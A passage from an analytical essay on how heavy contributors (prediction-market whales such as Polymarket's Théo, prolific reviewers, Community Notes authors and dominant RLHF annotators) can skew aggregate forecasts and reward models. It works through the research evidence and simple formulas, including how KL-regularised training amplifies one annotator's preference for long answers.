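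Another part of the gap may arise because losing traders quit and winning traders continue. Suppose 1,000 people with no skill each buy a share for 50 cents, and anyone who loses quits. About 500 leave after one trade. About 31 make a sixth trade, having won their first five. The users who traded only once all lost, and the most active users look skilled, although everyone is guessing. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge this kind of sorting, and say that their argument does not require active traders to be more skilled.

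They argue that heavy traders' bets do not follow their politics. Among people with ten or fewer trades, those whose home zip code voted 10 points more Republican put about 5 points more of their money on Republican outcomes. Among people with more than 100 trades, the difference was under 1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is some evidence that heavy traders are less biased, but much of the drop comes from people who bet on both sides. Among heavy traders who mostly backed one side, those in strongly Republican zip codes still put 20 points more of their money on Republicans than those in strongly Democratic ones.

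Crane and Strumpf also compared Kalshi with PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, so nobody could take a very large position. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Over the last month of the presidential race, PredictIt scored 0.219, while four markets without such a limit scored between 0.166 and 0.185. They interpret PredictIt's worse score as a result of limiting how much profit-motivated traders could bet.

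The comparison rests on one outcome. Trump won, so every forecaster that gave him a higher probability got a better score. PredictIt's average price for Trump was 53%, and a constant forecast of 53% would have scored $(1-0.53)^2 = 0.221$, almost exactly PredictIt's score. Had Harris won, PredictIt would have beaten all four. Kalshi led PredictIt only narrowly elsewhere, with scores of 0.182 to 0.193 in the two battleground states that both exchanges covered and 0.117 to 0.119 in two Senate races. These results are weak evidence that limiting stakes makes prices less accurate.

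### Market-making and forecasting

Many heavy traders are market makers, who post offers to buy and sell for others to accept. On Kalshi, 92% of the busiest group's trading in the main contracts came from people who held a substantial position on each side. Someone who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 makes 2 cents a share without any opinion about the election. This could explain how the group profited overall while slightly overpaying for the shares it bought in the presidential race.

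Market makers' profits can be hard to separate from those of good forecasters, because market makers may also earn most of their money from shares they hold when the event is decided. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) studied about 24 hours of trading in Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. Persistent market makers gained $45,300 after fees, while ordinary traders lost $66,700. Of the makers' profit, 91.4% came from shares they still held at settlement, and the rest came from buying and selling before it.

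Zang and colleagues attribute this to traders who overpay for one side. Suppose eager buyers will pay 35 cents for a share that wins 30% of the time. A maker who takes the other side pays 65 cents for a share that wins 70% of the time, and earns 5 cents on average by holding it. In a sense, the maker has forecast better than the buyers, but needs no special knowledge about Bitcoin, only an idea of how other traders misprice these contracts.

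The mistakes go in both directions, which suggests that exploiting them takes some judgment. In markets where the price kept moving one way, a side priced at about 29 cents won only about 7% of the time. In markets where the price kept reversing, it won about 37% of the time. A rule such as "always bet against the underdog" would make money in the first kind of market and lose it in the second. The sample covers one day and one type of contract, so the size of these effects may not carry over to markets on elections or wars.

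A similar pattern seems to hold across Polymarket. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million trades and found that successful traders mostly post limit orders, which are offers to trade at a stated price, while unsuccessful traders mostly accept others' offers. None of these studies divides all profits into a part from market-making and a part from better forecasts, and Zang and colleagues' results suggest that no clean division exists. Much of the profit seems to come from getting good prices from less careful traders. This helps make prices accurate by correcting those traders' mistakes, but it doesn't mean that the winners would give better probabilities if asked directly.

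### Skill and luck among Polymarket's winners

Profits on Polymarket are even more concentrated than trading. Akey and colleagues found that the top 1% of profitable users made 76.5% of all gains. About 40% of users made a profit, according to *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), an interview with three of the researchers. The top 1% of profitable users are therefore about 0.4% of everyone who traded.

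Large stakes and luck can produce profits about as concentrated as those on Polymarket, so concentration by itself is not evidence of skill. Suppose 10 people bet $100,000 each and 990 people bet $100 each, all on fair coin flips at even odds. If half of each group wins, the 5 large winners gain $500,000 in total and the 495 small winners gain $49,500, so the top 1% of winners make 91% of the gains.

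Traders' good results should persist if they come from skill rather than luck. Akey and colleagues found that monthly performance persists modestly, but they warn that this may reflect which traders stay in the sample. If losing traders leave, those who remain will tend to have good records.

A second working paper, *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026) by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, compared the records of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025 with what luck would produce. The Jerusalem Post reports that about 3% of the accounts accounted for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer. Of the accounts classified as skilled, 44% remained skilled in later data. If they had only been lucky, the percentage classified as skilled again should have been about as small as the percentage among all other accounts. Some traders therefore seem to have lasting skill.

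In the same research, only 12% of the biggest winners did better than the luck benchmark, and about 60% of the lucky winners later lost money. According to LeCompte's summary of the results in *Wisdom of a Few?*, skilled traders were 3.1% of accounts and market makers 0.1%, and together they took over 30% of profits. That leaves up to 70% for accounts with no demonstrated skill. A developer who picked forecasters by their total winnings would mostly pick lucky people with large stakes.

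Fan and colleagues asked what the skill consists of. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines, such as whether the United States will strike Iran by the end of February, March or December. A trader can profit by knowing whether an event will happen or by knowing when. Let $q$ be the number of shares bought, $p$ their price, and $\pi$ the price for the latest deadline. Then $G = p/\pi$ is the market's probability that the event meets the earlier deadline if it happens at all. With $y$ and $Y$ equal to 1 if the event happens by the earlier and the latest deadline, the profit is

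$$q(y-p) = qG\,(Y-\pi) + qY\,(y-G).$$

The first term on the right is the profit from betting that the event will happen, and the second is the profit from timing. One week before the American strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, a share in a strike by February 28 cost 20 cents, and one in a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents. Someone who bought 100 of the February shares made $80. Since $G$ was 0.27, about $7 of that came from betting on a strike at all, and about $73 from betting on the date.

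To test for luck, Fan and colleagues took each account that had traded on at least five questions and randomly flipped the direction of its bets on each question, 2,000 times. A skilled trader's real bets should do clearly better than most of the flipped ones. They estimate that 1.4% to 3.8% of accounts had real skill at timing and almost none had skill at predicting whether an event would happen. The top 1% of accounts took 80% of the timing profits. However, these accounts' trades did not help predict events within days any better than current prices already did.

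Profit can also come from inside information. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* examined long-shot bets on military events. Suspected insiders had an average return of 132%, while accounts it classified as whales lost 2%. If the group identified suspects partly by their success, their high return is partly a result of the definition. Akey and colleagues concluded that insider trading probably does not explain the largest winners' performance across Polymarket as a whole. Insiders make prices more accurate, but one or two such wins give no reason to trust them on other subjects.

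### Frequent reviewers

Users of rating sites also contribute unequally, though it is harder to say by how much. Kostakos (2009), in *Is the crowd's wisdom biased?*, collected 379,651 film ratings by 134,272 Amazon users. Of these users, 58% had posted only one rating, and the most active 5% had each posted more than seven. On BookCrossing, a site for sharing books, 56% had posted only one rating, and the most active 5% had each posted more than 30. The data available from the film site IMDb did not identify who had posted each rating.

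Scientific American's *Manipulation of the Crowd* (2010) reported that a small percentage of users in the Amazon data wrote "a huge majority" of the reviews. Kostakos's published figures do not support such a strong claim about the top 5% of users, who posted at least 14% and at most 53% of all ratings. The lower bound holds because each of these 6,700 people posted at least eight ratings. The upper bound holds because the other 95% posted at least 177,000 ratings, since 58% of users posted one and 37% posted at least two.

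Kostakos told the magazine that nothing suggests these reviewers are good at reviewing: "They just do a lot of it." His study does not test their accuracy. It does suggest that they have the most influence over obscure items, because people who rated once tended to choose popular items, while heavy users of BookCrossing mostly rated obscure books. A heavy user with a tiny share of the site's ratings may therefore supply half the ratings for a book that only two people have reviewed. Kostakos recommended using these people to reduce the number of items with a single rating, which would be sensible if the alternative is one rating from a stranger.

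Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Picky*, provide better evidence on how experienced reviewers judge. They combined IMDb data with individual ratings from MovieLens and used awards and nominations as an outside measure of film quality. The films that experienced users rated were better on average, but these users gave lower ratings than novices to more than 98% of films.

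This can put films in the wrong order even if everyone rates honestly. Suppose novices would give one film 8.0 and another 7.7, and experienced users would give each film a point less. If experienced users supply 60% of the ratings for the first film and 10% for the second, the first averages 7.4 and the second 7.6, so the film both groups prefer ranks lower because more of its ratings came from stricter users.

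Bondi and colleagues' correction compares each user's ratings with the average for the same films. It then raises the ratings of strict users, lowers those of lenient ones and recalculates every film's average. Because strictness also affected the first averages, the procedure repeats these steps until the averages stop changing. The correction reversed more than 8% of the comparisons between films, and the new ratings matched awards and nominations more closely. This test is imperfect because the people who hand out awards may have similar tastes to frequent film-watchers.

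In their summary for managers, *Research: How Top Reviewers Skew Online Ratings* (2025), Bondi and colleagues add that IMDb's 1,000 most active users largely like the same films as its average users but give lower scores to nearly everything. Removing the active users' ratings would waste useful information, and giving them extra weight without correcting for strictness would penalise good films further.

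The top 1,000 users cannot have much effect on a typical film in this study. Its 9,000 films had more than 650 million ratings, an average of about 72,000 each. If all 1,000 users rated a film one point below everyone else, its average would fall by only 0.014 points. The bias must come mostly from the much larger number of moderately experienced users. Capping the number of ratings per person would do little to reduce this bias, because it comes from who chooses to watch which film.

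Asking annotators to choose between two chatbot answers avoids this problem of scale, since a strict annotator and a lenient one can both pick the same answer. The problem would return if annotators scored answers instead and the experienced ones received harder prompts.

### Who writes successful Community Notes

On Community Notes, a note becomes public only if users with different viewpoints rate it helpful, which seems to measure quality more directly. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that the top 1% of writers wrote 36% of these helpful notes from 2024 to mid-2026, and the top 7.5% wrote half. But these shares depend on both how many notes people write and how often their notes are rated helpful.

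About a tenth of notes are rated helpful. If every author had that same chance with each note, someone who wrote one note would have a 90% chance of it not being rated helpful, while someone who wrote 100 would expect ten helpful notes. The most active authors would dominate the list of helpful notes without being any better at writing them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that most contributors have never had a note rated helpful, and equal chances would explain much of that too. The percentage of each author's notes that are rated helpful would separate skill from activity better than the total number of helpful notes does.

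X selects note authors to some extent. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that new contributors can only rate notes. They gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status, lose points when they don't, and need five points before they can write. When enough users ask for a note on a post, X alerts authors whose earlier notes have done well. These rules may raise the quality of heavy authors' work, but they also give successful authors more chances to succeed, so an author with a lucky start could stay ahead for some time.

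A heavy note author has less power over the outcome than a heavy annotator. The author chooses which posts to propose notes for and what the notes contain, but other people's ratings determine whether the public sees them. In most preference datasets, the annotator's choice goes straight into the training data.

### Heavy annotators

Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data by chatting with a model and choosing the better of two answers at each turn. The researchers vetted the workers by checking samples of their writing, on the theory that people who write well and hold interesting conversations will also judge answers well. They did not filter workers by label quality.

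When the researchers later compared labels, crowdworkers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. How accurate this makes the crowdworkers depends on how accurate the researchers were. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right with probability $a$, where

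$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.63,$$

which gives about 75%. And if many of the choices were matters of taste, some of the disagreement was not a mistake by anyone.

The 63% is an average, so we can't tell from it whether the most prolific crowdworkers did better or worse than the others. It does give some reason to doubt that choosing crowdworkers for their writing ability can replace checking their labels. Anthropic's models still improved when trained on this data, since many individual errors can cancel out, though errors from a habit shared by several of the 20 would not.

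Volunteer projects can be just as uneven. More than 13,500 people contributed to OpenAssistant, an open project that collected about 161,000 chat messages and ratings of their quality. Köpf and colleagues (2023) warn in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that a small group of very active users supplied a disproportionate share of the data, which may therefore over-represent their values and interests. These users had the time and wanted to take part, but nobody had selected them for their judgment.

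The Aya dataset had many contributors overall but few in some languages. About 3,000 people wrote or edited its 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages. Singh and colleagues (2024) caution in *Aya Dataset* that some languages had only a few active annotators, whose habits may therefore be over-represented. Two people who wrote all 1,000 examples in one language would have written only 0.5% of the dataset, but they would dominate that language, just as the annotator who gave every label on tax dominated that topic. A developer who checks concentration only across the whole dataset would miss this.

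Recent figures are scarce. Some research datasets, such as the video-emotion one in the table, identify the annotator behind each label, but developers of the leading commercial models do not publish how many labels each annotator gave, or even how many annotators they used. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether today's reward models depend on 20 people or 20,000. A developer could answer this by publishing only the number of labels each annotator gave, without names or the labels themselves.

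### How long a record has to be

A trader's profits can show skill if the trader makes many bets that settle independently. For a trader with no skill who buys shares at 50 cents, the win rate after $n$ bets has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A trader who wins 55% of the time therefore needs about 400 bets for the lead of 5 percentage points to reach two standard errors. About 2.3% of traders with no skill would also pass this test, or 23,000 in a million. Testing them again on another 400 bets would rule out nearly all of them.

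Five thousand trades on one presidential election are far weaker evidence of a trader's skill than 400 small bets on unrelated questions, because nearly all the election trades depend on the same outcome. When judging skill, the number of independent outcomes matters more than the number of trades or the amount of money bet, although a large trader's influence on the price depends mainly on the money.

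An annotator's 3,000 labels show that the annotator had time to do the work, and they let a developer precisely measure habits such as how often the annotator chooses the longer answer. But the labels don't include outcomes, so the developer still has to test the annotator on items with known answers to learn how often the annotator's choices are right.

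## Whether other traders correct a dominant one

A market price can be accurate even when its largest trader is wrong, if other traders notice the mistake and bet enough money against it. The best-known test came in autumn 2024, when one French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump.

### The French trader on Polymarket

The trader, who called himself Théo, used four Polymarket accounts: Fredi9999, PrincessCaro, Theo4 and Michie. Semafor put his bets at $45 million and reported that Trump's odds on the site rose from 50% in early October, roughly in line with the polls, to 61%. Just before the vote, Kelly reported in DL News that Théo held more than 20% of the shares on Trump winning the election and over 40% of those on him winning the popular vote. The largest holder of Harris shares had 7% of them.

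Théo told the Wall Street Journal that he only wanted to make money and had no political agenda, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *The French ‘whale’ who made massive pro-Trump bets is only doing it*. He thought the polls underestimated Trump, as they had in 2016 and 2020, partly because some supporters would not admit their choice. He split his purchases into small trades to keep the price from rising while he bought, and a single account placed over 450 bets during one ten-hour period. Someone who wanted to push up Trump's odds for political effect would have little reason to keep the price down. He made about $40 million, according to Lake (2024), in *A mystery Polymarket trader bet major money that Trump would win*.

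Forecasters elsewhere did not follow Polymarket's price up. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* compares Polymarket with Metaculus, a forecasting site where people stake their reputation instead of money. Until early October, Polymarket's odds for Trump were consistently about 4 points above those on Metaculus. The gap was 13 points at the height of Théo's buying, and just before the election Polymarket was at about 60% and Metaculus at about 50%. The post estimates that Polymarket would have been at 54% without Théo.

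Trump's price on smaller betting exchanges rose with his price on Polymarket, but this was not independent confirmation. If Trump shares cost less on one exchange than on another, traders can buy on the first and sell on the second, which pulls the prices together. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms during the campaign and attributed nearly 85% of price discovery, a measure of where lasting price changes originate, to Polymarket and Betfair. A platform's share can include changes that began with one trader's money as well as changes that began with news.

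### What one election result can show

After Trump won, Polymarket announced that it had proved the wisdom of markets over polls, the media and pundits. Astral Codex Ten replied that the result was almost no evidence either way. Suppose someone is 90% sure that 50% was the better forecast and gives a 10% chance to 60%. After Trump's victory, their confidence in the 50% forecast should be

$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.6}=0.88.$$

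Whatever the person believed beforehand, the victory multiplies the odds favouring the 60% forecast over the 50% one by only 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Even if 60% was exactly right, it would typically take about 150 similar elections for the evidence to favour it by 20 to 1.

Supporters of the markets can point to a longer record. The statistician Harry Crane told Fortune (2024) before the vote that markets tend to be the single best source of information available. Tangle's *Lessons from the election you could bet on* reports that markets beat the polls in seven of eight key races in 2024, and cites a study of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The eight races are much weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be, because the same national swing affected all of them. The older study is good evidence for prediction markets in general, but it used the Iowa Electronic Markets,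 which cap each person's stake at $500, so it can't show whether other traders correct a dominant one.

Astral Codex Ten accepts that Théo's willingness to risk so much is some reason to take his opinion seriously, but mentions another bettor who staked $5 million and lost. The post gives little weight to the private polls Théo commissioned, because they were probably not much better than public ones. It also questions why the best estimate of Trump's chances should depend on how much money Théo had. If he had recently spent half of it on a yacht, the price would have been several points lower, although nobody would have known any less about the election.

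Companies that run prediction markets can also defend them by arguing that one outcome cannot refute a forecast. In August 2026, Kalshi's traders gave a candidate named Hong a 95% chance of winning a Wisconsin election that Hong lost. The company's founders replied that 5% is not 0%, according to Fortune (2026). They were right, but Hong's loss is far more informative than Trump's victory. Compared with a rival forecast of 50%, it shifts the odds towards the rival by a factor of 0.5/0.05, or 10.

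### Why the price stayed high

Every share that Théo bought had a seller, so many people bet against him. At 60 cents a share, they had to put up about $30 million against his $45 million. But they demanded a higher price to do so, and the gap between the market and Metaculus stayed wide.

Astral Codex Ten attributes this to how few people were able and willing to bet more. Someone who gave Trump a 50% chance could buy shares against him at 40 cents. Under the Kelly rule, that person would stake a sixth of their wealth, or about $166,000 for a millionaire, so 180 millionaires could match a bet of $30 million. But hardly anyone risks so much on one event, and at a more realistic $2,000 each, it would take 15,000 people. Americans also needed a cryptocurrency account, a digital wallet and a way around the site's ban on US users.

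### Experiments that push prices on purpose

Nobody knows what Polymarket's price would have been without Théo. Researchers can avoid this problem by moving prices at random and comparing them with prices they leave alone.

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, made large temporary bets at racetracks, where the odds depend on how much money bettors have put on each horse. He chose pairs of horses with similar odds, bet $500 or $1,000 on one, and later cancelled the bet. The bet visibly moved the odds until he cancelled it. It also drew slightly more money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Some bettors apparently took the large bet as a tip, and others didn't.

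Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) ran a laboratory market, which Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) describe in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. A share paid one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and the other half knew the other, so together they had enough information to work out what it would pay. Some traders also earned a bonus if the median price was high. Their attempts to raise the price failed because the other traders knew which way they would push and allowed for it.

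Real election markets have often recovered quickly too. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, examined two sudden sell-offs of George W. Bush shares on the exchange TradeSports in 2004. On October 15, one trader drove the price from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. The price took about 45 minutes to recover from a 13-point fall on September 13. Even a price change that lasts minutes can be worth paying for if the aim is publicity. The October trader spent about $20,000 and got national press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal would have cost $200,000.

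Rhode and Strumpf also studied New York's election betting from 1880 to 1944, when party operatives bet openly. After newspapers alleged manipulation in a presidential race, the price typically returned to its earlier range within two days. In 2000, one of the two researchers made 11 random investments in the Iowa presidential markets, totalling about 2% of all trading. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching, and prices typically returned to their initial level within a few hours.

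A much larger experiment found that prices had only partly recovered after 60 days. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly divided 817 markets on the site Manifold into three groups. They raised the price by 5 points in one group, lowered it by 5 points in another and left the third alone. The gap between the raised and lowered groups was 10 points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

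Recovery in the first week depended on the type of market:

| Markets | Gap after one week | Part of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Same question also on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 47% |
| Not on Metaculus | 7.7 points | 23% |
| More trading in the day before the push | 4.9 points | 51% |
| Less trading in the day before | 8.1 points | 19% |
| More traders | 6.7 points | 33% |
| Fewer traders | 8.3 points | 17% |

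Only the difference by recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, but all three differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi's theory predicts. In their model, traders have limited money and may treat the price as information. If the price rises from 50% to 55% and a trader thinks someone else may know something, the trader raises their estimate and bets less against the change. An outside forecast such as Metaculus's gives traders something besides the price to rely on.

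These markets were small, averaging 27 traders, and used a play currency that users could convert only into charitable donations. Each push used at most $2 worth of this currency. Larger markets should be harder to move, and prices in the most popular quarter of the sample did recover more, by 37% of the push in a week. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment with 4-point pushes in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, and prices again recovered substantially but not fully.

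The older studies, which seem to contradict this, could easily have missed a small lasting effect. Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that they needed 849 markets for a 90% chance of detecting a 3-point difference after a week, and the Iowa experiment had 11 trades in two linked markets. The size of the push probably matters too. When Bush fell to 10 in minutes without any news, traders could see that something was wrong, whereas a 5-point rise looks like an ordinary change of opinion. Théo's effect on Polymarket, spread over weeks, was more like the second case.

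### When the manipulator has a third of the money

Deck and colleagues designed a laboratory market to favour the manipulator. Eight traders each received 300 units of money and a hint, correct two-thirds of the time, about whether shares would pay 100 or nothing. In 16 of the 20 rounds, they were joined by a manipulator with 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. The manipulators knew what the shares would pay, and their own pay depended only on how badly they misled a group of forecasters who watched the market.

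Without manipulators, the correlation between average prices and the best estimate from all eight hints was 0.69, and 0.59 when the traders had extra cash. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02, so the price carried almost no information. Offers not yet accepted remained informative, because the manipulators mainly influenced completed trades.

These manipulators succeeded where Hanson, Oprea and Porter's had failed, partly because other traders could not know which way they would push prices and partly because losses did not deter them. In Hanson and Oprea's theory, uncertainty about a manipulator's target should improve prices by giving traders more reason to gather information, but the laboratory traders could not gather any because each had one fixed hint. The experiment had only one session of each kind, so it shows that a rich manipulator can ruin a small market, but it can't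 be used to estimate how often that would happen.

In another experiment, reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that managers who suspected manipulation used prices too little and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### The Romney trader on Intrade

In 2012, a real trader on the exchange Intrade had a comparable share. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) uses records of every trade in Intrade's presidential market. The trader's account, one of about 6,300, supplied a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks before the election, and lost nearly $7 million when Barack Obama won.

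Unlike Théo, who hid his orders, this trader displayed them. On the afternoon of Election Day, the market had offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts, each worth $10 if he won, at 70% or 71% of that value. Nobody could push Obama's price higher without first buying all of them. Buying just those offered at the three lowest prices would have cost over $100,000, and traders could not quickly send new money to the exchange. The trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold the price. Obama's odds on Betfair rose during the evening as results came in, while Intrade's barely moved. When the trader withdrew at about 9 p.m., Intrade's price jumped to Betfair's level.

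Traders could have profited from the price difference for months. On October 3, according to Rothschild, a Romney contract cost 19.6 cents on Betfair while buyers on Intrade offered 29.8 cents. Someone who bought on Betfair and sold on Intrade would have tied up 89.8 cents and received a dollar whoever won, an 11% return in five weeks. Betfair's fees, currency conversion and the need to deposit money on both exchanges reduced the profit. The trade was still nearly riskless, but it did not attract enough money to close the gaps of 5 to 10 points that persisted between the exchanges.

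Rothschild and Sethi could not establish the trader's motive. The trader may have sincerely believed in Romney's chances, but could have bought Romney contracts for consistently less on Betfair. A hedge against a bet on falling stock prices seems unlikely, because stocks did not respond to the campaign as such a hedge would require. Rothschild and Sethi find it more plausible that the trader was trying to keep up donations and morale. In another version of the paper, they call the manipulation "modestly successful" but note that the market's forecasting accuracy was still high.

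### How a whale's share translates into error

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated 100 well-informed traders and one whale whose opinion never changes. As in the market of Kelly bettors, the price settles at roughly the average belief weighted by money. If the whale has a fraction $\rho$ of the money and overestimates the true probability by $\Delta$, while the others are right on average, the price is too high by

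$$\delta = \rho\,\Delta.$$

Smart and colleagues report that the whale needed about 40% of the money to cause meaningful error. That figure depends on their assumption that the whale is only 10 points off, so a 40% share produces a 4-point error. A whale who is 40 points off would produce the same error with 10% of the money.

The formula gives the price at which the market settles, so the distortion lasts as long as the whale keeps both the money and the opinion, although they describe it as temporary. In practice it usually ends when the event happens, or when the whale stops trading, as on Intrade.

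The error grows if other traders partly follow the price. Suppose each gives the price a weight of $h$ and their own accurate information a weight of $1-h$. The same weighted average then gives

$$\delta = \frac{\rho\,\Delta}{\rho+(1-\rho)(1-h)}.$$

A whale with 30% of the money whose estimate is 10 points off moves the price by 3 points if $h=0$ and by 4.6 if $h=0.5$. If $h=1$, the price moves by 10 points, because nobody else contributes any information. In the simulations, weak or moderate herding hardly affected how fast the price recovered from a shock, but very strong herding slowed the recovery and made the price oscillate.

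This helps explain how Théo could have had such a large effect. His actual estimate is unknown, but if he put Trump at 90% and everyone else put Trump at 54%, Théo would have needed a sixth of the money to raise the price to 60%. If the others gave the price half the weight in their own estimates, an eleventh would have been enough.

### Markets with position limits

A position limit, which caps each trader's stake, prevents such cases directly. American political markets had tight limits before 2024. Jacobin's *Gambling on the Wisdom of Crowds Is a Bad Bet* (2026) reports that a court ruling two months before the election raised the largest legal bet from $850 to $7 million.

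Betting limits also prevent one well-informed person from correcting many misinformed ones. Long after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, PredictIt, which had an $850 limit, still gave Trump a 9% chance of being the next president. Someone who bet the maximum against this at 91 cents a share would have made about $84 before fees. Few people would bother for that, and no single trader could bet $1 million to correct the price.

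The most extensive comparison seems to favour limits. Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, analysed more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of the election, prices predicted the right outcome in 93% of PredictIt's markets, 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

Much of the difference in accuracy comes from the types of questions the platforms offered. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket had many niche questions, such as the exact margin of victory or whether a candidate would say a particular word. When Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, although PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Markets with more trading were not more accurate.

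PredictIt's remaining lead could still reflect easier questions within each type. Rasooly and Rozzi counted 10 markets on PredictIt in August 2024, compared with 312 on Kalshi and 504 on Polymarket. The percentage of correct calls depends heavily on how uncertain the events are. A site that lists only events with a 67% chance and prices them perfectly will be right 67% of the time, while a site that lists mostly safe seats can reach 93% without special skill.

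Crane and Strumpf's comparison of the presidential race favoured the markets without a limit, but it rested on a single outcome. Neither study isolates the effect of limits, because the platforms also differ in their users, fees and questions. An exchange could run a better test by opening several copies of the same market with different limits, although traders who used more than one copy would tend to bring the prices closer together.

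Clinton and Huang's other results suggest that traders leave errors uncorrected even in the biggest markets. The prices of a Harris share and a Trump share should add up to one dollar, but they did not on 62 of the 65 days before the election. Opportunities for riskless profit were most common in the last two weeks.

### When token holders decide the outcome

Traders who think a price is wrong can bet against it, but not against the verdict that settles the market. Polymarket used a system called UMA to settle the presidential market. As Lake describes it, someone proposes an outcome, and anyone can challenge it within two hours by posting a bond. If there is a dispute, people who own UMA's tokens vote on it.

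A person who casts 25% of the tokens in a vote wins if more than a third of the remaining tokens are cast the same way, whatever the evidence. A trader who knows the right answer can buy more shares in it, but shares carry no votes. To oppose the large holder, the trader would have to buy tokens or persuade other holders.

The token holders' vote also determines who gets paid. Traders who bet against a whale that misprices an election profit when the election result comes in, but they lose their money if a large token holder imposes a false verdict. A holder who also owns shares in the disputed market has a reason to vote for the outcome that pays them. Dishonest verdicts could lower the value of the tokens, which gives large holders some reason to be honest, but this may not be enough when they stand to gain more from a single market than they would lose on their tokens.

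### What correction requires

Other traders can correct a dominant trader if they have enough money to oppose it, know that the price is wrong, and can expect a trustworthy settlement soon enough to make the bet worthwhile. These conditions held fairly well for the Iowa trades. On Polymarket, Théo's opponents could expect a settlement but apparently had too little money, and his use of four accounts made it harder to tell that one person was doing the buying.

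Star ratings meet only part of one condition. Everyone can see the average, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can post a rating. But someone who is very sure cannot give their rating more weight, and earns nothing by being right. In the first section's example, one person used five accounts to post five one-star ratings, which lowered a café's score from 4.5 to 3.8. To bring it back to 4.5, 35 new customers would all have to give five stars. The person with five accounts loses nothing, because no event settles what the score should have been.

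A typical feedback dataset meets none of the conditions. Annotators get no reward for correcting others, there is no settlement, and they usually don't see one another's choices. In the running example, the heavy annotator could pick the long answer 3,000 times, and the 70 others, who mostly prefer the short one, would not know.

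## How far one source can move a reward model

A heavy annotator's habit meets no opposing bets, and the training that follows can enlarge it many times over. Take the dataset of 10,000 labels again, and suppose each comparison is between a long answer and a short one that is otherwise just as good. The heavy annotator gives 3,000 labels and always picks the long answer. The other 70 annotators don't care about length, so their 7,000 labels split evenly. (In the first section, they leaned towards the short answer.) The long answer wins 6,500 comparisons, or 65%, and the Bradley-Terry fit puts it ahead by

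$$\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} = 0.62.$$

Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that people mildly prefer long answers, although 70 of the 71 annotators have no such preference.

### How training enlarges a small lead

The developer next trains a chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. To keep it from drifting too far, most methods subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, and so maximise

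$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the original model}.$$

The smaller the penalty coefficient $\beta$, the further the model can move. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived the best solution for a choice between two answers. If the long answer wins a fraction $p$ of the comparisons, then

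$$\text{odds of the long answer after training} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1 the exponent is 10, so training multiplies the odds by $(0.65/0.35)^{10}$, or about 490. A model that wrote the long answer half the time before training writes it 99.8% of the time afterwards, and one that wrote it 1% of the time writes it 83% of the time.

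The penalty is too small to prevent this. Writing the long answer every time instead of half the time raises the average reward by 0.31, while the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 2$, or 0.07. The table shows how often the trained model writes the long answer if the original model wrote it half the time.

| Share of labels from the annotator who always picks the long answer | Comparisons the long answer wins | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
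|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 50.7% | 50.7% | 57% | 94% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 65% | 65% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The first row shows the heavy annotator's share after a cap of 100 labels per person. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the cap removes most of the distortion. With $\beta$ at 0.01, one person in 71 still makes the model write the long answer nearly every time if the others are exactly divided.

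In the first section's version, the other annotators favour the short answer 60% of the time. A model trained only on their labels, with $\beta$ at 0.1, would write the long answer 2% of the time. Adding the heavy annotator's labels raises that to 96%, and applying the cap brings it back to 2%.

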